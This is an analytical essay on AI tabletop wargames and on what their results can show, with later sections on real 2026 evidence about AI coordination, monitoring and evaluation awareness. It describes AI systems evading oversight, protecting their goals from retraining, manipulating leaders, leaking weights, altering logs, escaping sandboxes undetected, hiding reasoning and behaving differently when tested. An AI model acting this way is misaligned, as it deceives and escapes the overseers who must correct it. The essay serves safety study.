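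Kwa wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games, but he thought it very possible that an AI could both follow its specification and be highly persuasive. He suggested that developers err on the side of a stronger kind of corrigibility, in which AIs take particular care to avoid undue influence over their users. This would be difficult to specify, because a president who asks an adviser whether to sign a treaty wants an answer that might change his mind, and good advice and manipulation may lead him to the same decision.

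The format may exaggerate the danger. When one participant speaks for every AI, the president, the chief executive and the Chinese leader may all be taking advice from the same person, who knows what each of them has said. Real AI advisers from competing companies would find it harder to coordinate. But Kwa set the takeover at a stage when the AI was still only as persuasive as a human can be, so a persuasive person can act it out fairly well.

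Persuasion plays a larger part in the AI Futures Project's later written scenario about competing AIs than it did in AI 2027. In the later scenario, Agent-4 and a rival American AI test each other for misalignment, and the US president then orders Agent-4 to shut down. The tests are inconclusive because Agent-4 has altered its own logs and thrown suspicion on the rival. Agent-4 then leaks its weights onto the internet and contacts leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance, and it offers to help them catch up. The leaders don't need to trust Agent-4 completely, as long as they trust Washington less. The AI Futures Project wrote both sides of that conversation, whereas Kwa's AI player had to persuade people who could say no.

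### Who writes the system prompt

The players used OpenAI's published model specification as the text the AI was supposed to follow. As they applied it, the AI was to put principles such as human rights first and obeying the system prompt second.

This order became important when people at an American AI company fought over control of the company. A principle about human rights rules out some commands, but it doesn't determine which of two executives is in charge. The AIs would take instructions from whoever wrote the system prompt, so a faction that physically controlled the computers could beat one with a better legal claim.

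By contrast, the AI that withheld capabilities work from the Trump administration had decided for itself who should lead. The AIs in Optimal China did not make that decision as long as their instructions stayed within the principles, so a coup inside the company could also give its leaders control of the AIs. A specification could try to avoid both problems by naming a legitimate authority and explaining how an AI should recognise it, but its writers would have to foresee the dispute.

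The AI player also often had AIs with different system prompts conflict with each other. A company can give one model to two customers who want opposite things, and if the model follows its operators' instructions, its copies will work against each other. An AI player who speaks for all the copies then has to decide whether their shared values outweigh their separate instructions.

### How many AIs to represent

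One reader was glad that the game had included AIs with different system prompts, but didn't know how much use it had made of them. The reader expected most of an AI's goals to come from its system prompt and surrounding software, as they do today, with the specification mostly setting limits. The same weights could then produce thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals. A game with one to four AIs would leave out nearly all of that variety, and the reader thought a more decentralised version would be interesting.

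An organiser replied that the game had been about as decentralised as the reader expected, but that computing power was very unevenly distributed. All the AIs running in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt, or a few variants designed to work together for the company's goals. They made up 20 percent of the world's AI population at first and slightly more than half at one point. The game had thousands or millions of factions, but the top five controlled about 90 percent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The organiser therefore thought it reasonable to model the world as one to four AI factions, plus many minor AIs that could cause trouble and raise warnings.

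The growth of OpenAI's share matters more than the number of factions. If the top five held 90 percent of everything and the largest held 20 percent, the other four would have averaged 17.5 percent each. Any two of them together could have outweighed the leader, but once the leader held more than half, even all the others combined could not. A game with a single AI faction would fairly simplify that later stage but would leave out the earlier one, when the smaller factions could still have combined against the leader.

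According to another reply, the game tried to represent the public's AIs. In one phase, the leading company didn't release its best model, so one AI with nearly 50 percent of the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. In another, the public had access to the most advanced AIs. The public's AIs didn't change the outcome much, but they could have if there had been a pause. For example, a pause might have stopped the leading company from training anything better while millions of people kept using the models they already had. The reply conceded that nobody can list millions of goals in a game.

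The organiser's figures answer the reader's point only if the copies inside one company share a goal. This is plausible when a company writes one prompt and designs its AIs to cooperate. It is less clear when a company divides its AIs into thousands of teams with separate assignments. The power struggle also showed how quickly one company's AIs could receive rival instructions. Counting by computing power gives little weight to a small AI that advises a president, although the organiser did include access to powerful people among the things that were concentrated.

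The disagreement is about whether an AI's lasting goals are in its weights or in its instructions. In the written scenario about competing AIs, Agent-4 willingly gives copies of itself to governments, companies and even criminals, because it has learned to protect its goals from retraining and can refuse work that doesn't suit it. Dozens of hosts run it, but the copies remain one faction. If the reader is right, the same leak would create dozens of AIs that serve different masters and fight each other. An AI player can act out either theory, but a facilitator who chooses one before the game starts settles much of what the AIs can do together.

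The organiser invited the reader to join a game and to design a variant of the scenario.

### The Montréal session

Other groups have changed the format to different degrees. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance announced a session at Omega Labs, a community space, that stays close to the AI Futures Project's own version, with the later start in January 2028. Participants can play the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs, or a leading AI company, whose leadership and safety team are both listed. The facilitator is called "Reality". Turns last about 30 minutes and the session three to four hours, which leaves time for at most eight turns, and fewer after a briefing and a discussion.

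According to the announcement, players should act as their characters realistically would, given each character's knowledge and incentives, to build the most plausible future they can. The later start makes this harder for the AI player, because the AI is no longer mainly a superb programmer and the player has to portray a more capable, less familiar character from the first turn.

The AI Futures Project hopes that millions of people will eventually play its planned online version, with language models as the other characters.

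### The exercise without an AI role

Sentient Futures changed the format much more for its animal-welfare game in Warsaw. The group first wrote the new scenario for the Compassionate Futures Summit, then revised it for the Warsaw players. The AI Futures Project gave early advice, and the organisers thank Lifland by name.

The Warsaw game's scenario began in January 2029, under a Vance administration. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for managing caged chickens on industrial farms, at home and in parts of Africa. Players had to decide how governments, companies and animal advocates would respond.

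Arguments for cheap, reliable food usually won. Animal advocates ran huge campaigns against Golden Wing chicken in several African regions, with little effect on consumers. When the European Union blocked the chicken on regulatory grounds, China offered a cage-free variety. In the first round, the United States banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. The ban held back the country's alternative-protein industry for the rest of the game. Sympathetic employees of AI companies became very rich and gave hundreds of millions of dollars to the movement. Later, the US government revoked the tax-exempt status of some organisations, and one frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president.

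The published roles for the Warsaw game did not include an AI. AI was important throughout, but as a technology that other players owned. It ran the chicken farms and sped up the development of alternative proteins. Several teams were unsure what the AIs of the period could do and tried to use specialised tools for unrelated jobs, such as using a protein-research model to target advocacy campaigns. In the original format, they could have asked the AI player, but would have had to judge whether the answer was helpful or self-serving.

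Leaving out the role suited the group's purpose, which was to find out whether the movement's strategies would survive rapid change. A scheming AI might have taken up much of the three hours and taught them little about farming. One participant said that normal campaigning had lost all its power and had not had time to work. Another thought the animal organisations were "woefully underprepared".

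Even so, the race between the United States and China took over the game. The two countries agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed. China began stockpiling food, and by the last turn the world seemed to be heading for a third world war. The organisers report that all their runs moved towards a conflict between the great powers, and they plan to make players spend more of their actions on animals next time. The players brought this rivalry into a game about chickens without an AI player to encourage it. In Optimal China, the AIs exploited that kind of rivalry.

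## What the reported outcomes can and cannot show

The AI Futures Project says that its games helped its own thinking about how AGI might go, and that many participants found them helpful too. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), an article on wargames and nuclear war, divides wargames into those that teach the players and those that answer a question for the organisers. Organisers may run the second kind once to explore an unfamiliar problem, or many times to draw inferences from the results. The AI Futures Project's modest claim is mostly about teaching and exploring, but people who retell the games often treat their outcomes as findings.

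Both players and facilitators come away with new opinions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running Intelligence Rising, the earlier game in which nobody plays the AI, made them much more worried that a race could lead to direct military conflict. It also made them more willing to accept China winning, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Nobody has shown that these new views are more accurate than the old ones. An organiser could ask players for written forecasts before and after a game and score them later, though most of the interesting questions would take years to resolve.

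The claim that games expose overlooked moves needs much less support, because one game is enough. In one game, an American AI went on strike against its own government while offering to sabotage China. A company can now check whether its plans would cope with that move. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the move came up in one game out of thirty or in ten, though the frequency matters a great deal for estimating how likely the move is.

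### What the goal draw does to the score

Suppose a group runs many games and reports how often the AIs take over. The goal draw gives the AI aligned, mixed or misaligned goals. As an invented example, suppose an aligned AI never takes over, an AI with mixed goals takes over in 30 percent of games, and a misaligned AI does so in 75 percent. If all three kinds of goals are equally likely, the AIs take over in (0 + 30 + 75) / 3 = 35 percent of games.

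If the organisers change the table that assigns goals to rolls of a six-sided die, so that one face gives aligned goals, two give mixed goals and three give misaligned goals, the rate becomes (1 × 0 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 75) / 6 = 47.5 percent. If they reverse the table, so that three faces give aligned goals and one gives misaligned goals, the rate falls to 22.5 percent. The rate changes even though the players are equally careful and each kind of AI is equally dangerous in every version.

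A group could avoid most of this problem by reporting results separately for each kind of goal. The figures of 0, 30 and 75 percent don't depend on the dice table, so other groups could compare their results with them. The figures would still be rough, because thirty games split evenly would include only ten with a misaligned AI, and a true rate of 75 percent would often produce anything from six to nine takeovers in those ten games.

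The organisers can fairly reply that they have published no takeover rate. But until somebody publishes one, outsiders can learn very little from a remark that humans usually lose these games, or usually win them.

### One win each

In one of Thomas Kwa's two games, a cautious American government led the pause and the humans won. In the other, the cautious government was Chinese and the AIs won. These results don't establish that a pause needs the American government to lead it.

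Suppose instead that the setup made no difference and each game was a fair coin toss. Two games would then have four equally likely results: the humans win both, the AIs win both, the humans win only the first, or the humans win only the second. The pattern Kwa saw would occur a quarter of the time by luck. If the organisers ran three games under each setup, the chance of the humans winning all three under one given setup and none under the other would be 1 in 64.

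Even then, the two sets of games might differ in more than the nationality of the cautious government. The AI in the Chinese-led game drew a strong desire for power. If the AI in the American-led game drew gentler goals, the humans might have won it under any government. The players may also have differed in skill, and Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have been bolder.

Kwa's account of the bargaining supports his conclusion better than the score does. He says that China had nothing to offer an American government that didn't care about a takeover, and readers can examine that argument without having attended the game. Panda and Reddie argue that when people play a wargame only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why the players made their decisions, so they consider the discussion afterwards essential. Notes taken during play would also help, since players who know the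 ending may remember their reasons as better than they were.

### A person in the AI's place

Adler conceded that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's. This matters less in games that the AI wins. If a person with half an hour per turn can talk a company into giving up its safeguards, a smarter opponent could presumably do it too, so the person's success sets a lower limit on the danger. But when the humans win, they have only beaten another person, and a superintelligence might still have beaten them.

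The lower limit also fails if the AI player succeeded by being unlike a real AI. An AI player starts with a short statement of goals, remembers it all afternoon and pursues it sensibly. Real models can be much less coherent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why an Anthropic model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A human player would find it very hard to invent behaviour like this, and the other players would probably object that it was incoherent.

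Panda and Reddie argue that wargames in which language models play all the sides provide data on language models, not on the people who would fight a war. Their argument also applies to games in which a person plays an AI. These games provide data on the person, including what that person believes about AIs.

An organiser could give the AI role to a language model, but the model's training would distort its play in other ways. Panda and Reddie discuss an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who set three leading models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear match-ups. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Panda and Reddie don't find this surprising, because the writing on strategy in the models' training data covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. A model in the AI role might similarly scheme because its training data includes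 many stories in which AIs scheme. Its scheming would be useful evidence about that model, but poor evidence about a later, more capable one.

### Abilities that the facilitator grants

When the AI tries something that the AI player can't do in person, such as breaking into a data centre or winning over a president it has studied for months, the facilitator decides how capable the AI is. Differences in that judgment compound over several attempts. If the AI needs to persuade three officials in turn, it succeeds with all three in 12.5 percent of games when the facilitator gives it a 50 percent chance with each, and in 51 percent when the chance is 80 percent. Two sensible facilitators could easily differ by that much, since experts disagree about how persuasive an AI could become.

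This matters less in Kwa's game, where the AI took over before its persuasion was superhuman and the other players could refuse. For stronger abilities, an organiser could write down the AI's chances of success before the game, then run the same scenario again with lower chances. If the humans lose both times, the disagreement about persuasion matters less than it seemed.

### Who plays, and which games people hear about

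Most of the players chose to spend an afternoon on AGI, and those at The Curve were already attending a conference about AI. Intelligence Rising has a similar selection problem, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that its later participants knew more about AI risk and portrayed their characters more confidently. Patterns across its four years of games may therefore partly reflect changes in who was playing.

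If players who have read the arguments for caution still race, less informed leaders will probably race too. This is a reasonable argument for finding the racing results more convincing, but it is weaker for results about trust in AI advisers. Players who already expect AIs to run the world within a few years may hand decisions to one sooner than a real cabinet would, because they expect the scenario to go that way.

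Confidentiality makes the reported outcomes harder to judge. Kwa played under the Chatham House Rule, so he could not reveal who the other players were, and readers can't tell whether a former official or a graduate student was playing China. The rule is useful because a serving official may refuse to speculate about abandoning Taiwan if the remark could appear under their name. But organisers can protect names and still publish how many officials attended, what goal the AI player drew and how the facilitator ruled.

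People may also be more likely to describe a funny game, because it makes a better story. Suppose the AI does something bizarre in 3 games out of 30. If people describe half of the bizarre games and one in twenty of the ordinary ones, they will on average describe 1.5 bizarre games and 1.35 ordinary ones. Someone who reads these stories would conclude that the AI behaves bizarrely in about half of all games, when the true figure is a tenth.

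The tendency to report funny games over dull ones doesn't matter to a reader who is collecting possible moves, since the funny games may well contain the most unexpected ones. Estimating how often something happens requires records of the dull games too. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising meant to keep such records but completed their forms for fewer than half of the games.

### Crises with no AI player

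RAND has kept better records of its Day After AGI exercises, in which nobody plays the AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run took two hours and had two turns. The 10 to 16 participants played the president's security advisers and did not have to prepare.

The scenario opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the advisers learn that the attackers were autonomous AI agents, which have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

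The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war that might require the United States to mobilise around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Since a government can hardly prepare to fight China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, the participants wanted a much faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

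In the second turn, participants in every run wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Some wanted the public to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck machines the country needed. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems the government would use to organise its response.

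Smith and colleagues also describe the participants without naming them. Of the 50, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One group had 11 officials and no analysts, and another had 11 analysts and one official. The worry about attribution came up in all four groups, so it is less likely to be peculiar to one profession.

But the four runs can't show how often a government would survive such an attack. The scenario was fixed in advance, and the researchers were collecting the questions participants asked and the capabilities they wished they had. The researchers also changed the scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion.

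*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 1 July 2026) reports on later exercises about a more ordinary danger, with one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

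Their crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public funding and the government's open support. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safety constraints and made its weights public, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem. Neither model had goals of its own in the scenario.

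The officials spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold for one. They could not test FlowGPT independently, so they had to rely on whatever its developer volunteered. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. The officials wanted to agree on thresholds in advance, review their countries' cyberdefences, and build their own capacity to evaluate AI. They also saw public funding as a way to make developers disclose more.

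### What a live AI player adds and costs

The AI in Robot Insurgency never communicated with the players. They had to guess what it wanted, and they asked for research into a rogue AI's motives and how to talk to one. An AI player could have answered them. It could have offered to restore the water supply in exchange for a data centre, or forged evidence that China had built it. Since the participants' whole response depended on who was to blame, a lie about that would have severely tested their judgment.

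The European officials already distrusted the developer's account of FlowGPT. A player in the AI role could have given them a second account, perhaps a more useful one, but they would then have had to decide whether they could trust a dangerous model's description of its own risks at all.

Having a person play the AI would make the runs harder to compare. All four American groups faced nearly the same AI, so when they reacted alike, the similarity was evidence about the participants and the problem. With four different AI players, one group might negotiate when another didn't just because its AI player was more charming. The player would also take up scarce time in a two-hour exercise and might teach officials to expect an enemy who wants to bargain.

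Organisers could give every AI player the same goal and list of opening moves, then run half the sessions with a silent AI and half with a live one. Smith and colleagues already plan similar tests of other features of the scenario, such as whether future participants do better when they can trace the attack quickly. If the groups with a live AI player made worse decisions, organisers would have a reason to use one, and they would also have learned something about how officials respond to a live player.

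### AIs acting together

Some claims from the games are about AIs more than people, and by late 2026 there was evidence from real models to compare them with. Several players came away expecting AIs to coordinate with each other. Adler wanted companies to monitor what their AIs say to one another, and Kwa thought AIs could use human conflicts to advance their own goals.

Real AIs have coordinated without permission. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviews the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and two other cases. In Anderson's account, the OpenAI agents called themselves a swarm, shared ways of breaking in, and cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

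This was different from the alliances in the games. The agents kept to one goal, which was to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Most seem to have looked for other agents after getting stuck. Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged bad behaviour more than it created it. OpenAI had also disabled monitoring systems for the evaluations and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Anderson says the public evidence is incomplete and calls some of his own claims speculative.

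Copies of one model can also work against one another. In an experiment that Anderson describes, Anthropic gave Claude agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert a shared codebase into. The agents tried to stop one another and sometimes escalated to self-replicating malware. This supports the reader of Kwa's account who expected an AI's instructions to matter more than its weights. The Hugging Face incident supports the opposite expectation, since many agents went along with one plan. An AI player who speaks for every copy can portray that kind of coordination fairly well, but will struggle to portray copies that sabotage one another.

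A team of AIs can also do harm without any of its members wanting to. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

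The agents could not meet both goals. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home at $500 each brings the average cost to $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was around 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two.

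Transcripts suggested why teams did worse than a single agent. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did find the problem, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. In a statistical model, those behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage. Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of the safety of the whole system.

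The result was less clear on a second task, a news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the same behaviours explained the gap less well. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and every agent was cooperative, so their result is little evidence about whether AIs would conspire. It does suggest that the games leave out a common way for a group of AIs to go wrong, since one person playing all the copies always knows whose job it is to check. Several people could play the AI with separate tasks and briefings, as players of The Treacherous Turn nearly do, and a facilitator could see whether anyone took responsibility for the whole.

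### Misalignment that tests miss

In Kwa's Chinese-led game, the American companies tested the AI but didn't discover that it wanted power. Real tests can miss a model's faults because the model hides them, because it behaves differently when it notices a test, or because the testers were looking for something else. The 2026 evidence is strongest for the first two causes.

Companies often use one AI to monitor another by checking its actions, its written reasoning or both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how well this works before companies release their models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

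According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve competition mathematics problems without writing down any working. The hardest problems it solved this way would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest solved by the best earlier model the institute had tested. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't read steps the model never writes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, though the models had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

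The institute also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an AI can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models had managed less than 15 percent. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent overall. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

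These results show what a model can do when somebody tells it to escape. Kwa's AI had no such instruction and didn't need to evade anything. The closest real parallel to an AI hiding its actions without being told to is probably the report, also in 凤凰网, that OpenAI's own agents had tried to alter their records and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. The agents' written reasoning remained readable in those cases, so OpenAI could at least see what they were doing.

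There is better evidence that models notice tests. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. In Anthropic's own automated audits, a judge that could see readouts of the model's internal state concluded in 43 percent of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 percent. cheema (2026) highlights the 43 percent figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

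A small experiment suggests that a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, cheats less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that invited cheating, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

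Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating Mythos 5's attacks as important evidence of misalignment, even though testers may be inclined to forgive them on reading that the model mistakenly took its targets for simulated people. Players in a tabletop exercise have a related excuse for recklessness, but they are right that the scenario isn't real.

All this supports the general claim that a dangerous model could pass its tests. It doesn't establish the failure in Kwa's game, where the AI passed honestly because its scruples kept it from doing anything the companies were testing for. A monitor can recognise a sandbox escape because researchers have defined what counts as one, but nobody in the game had defined how much influence an AI adviser should have over the people who write its rules.
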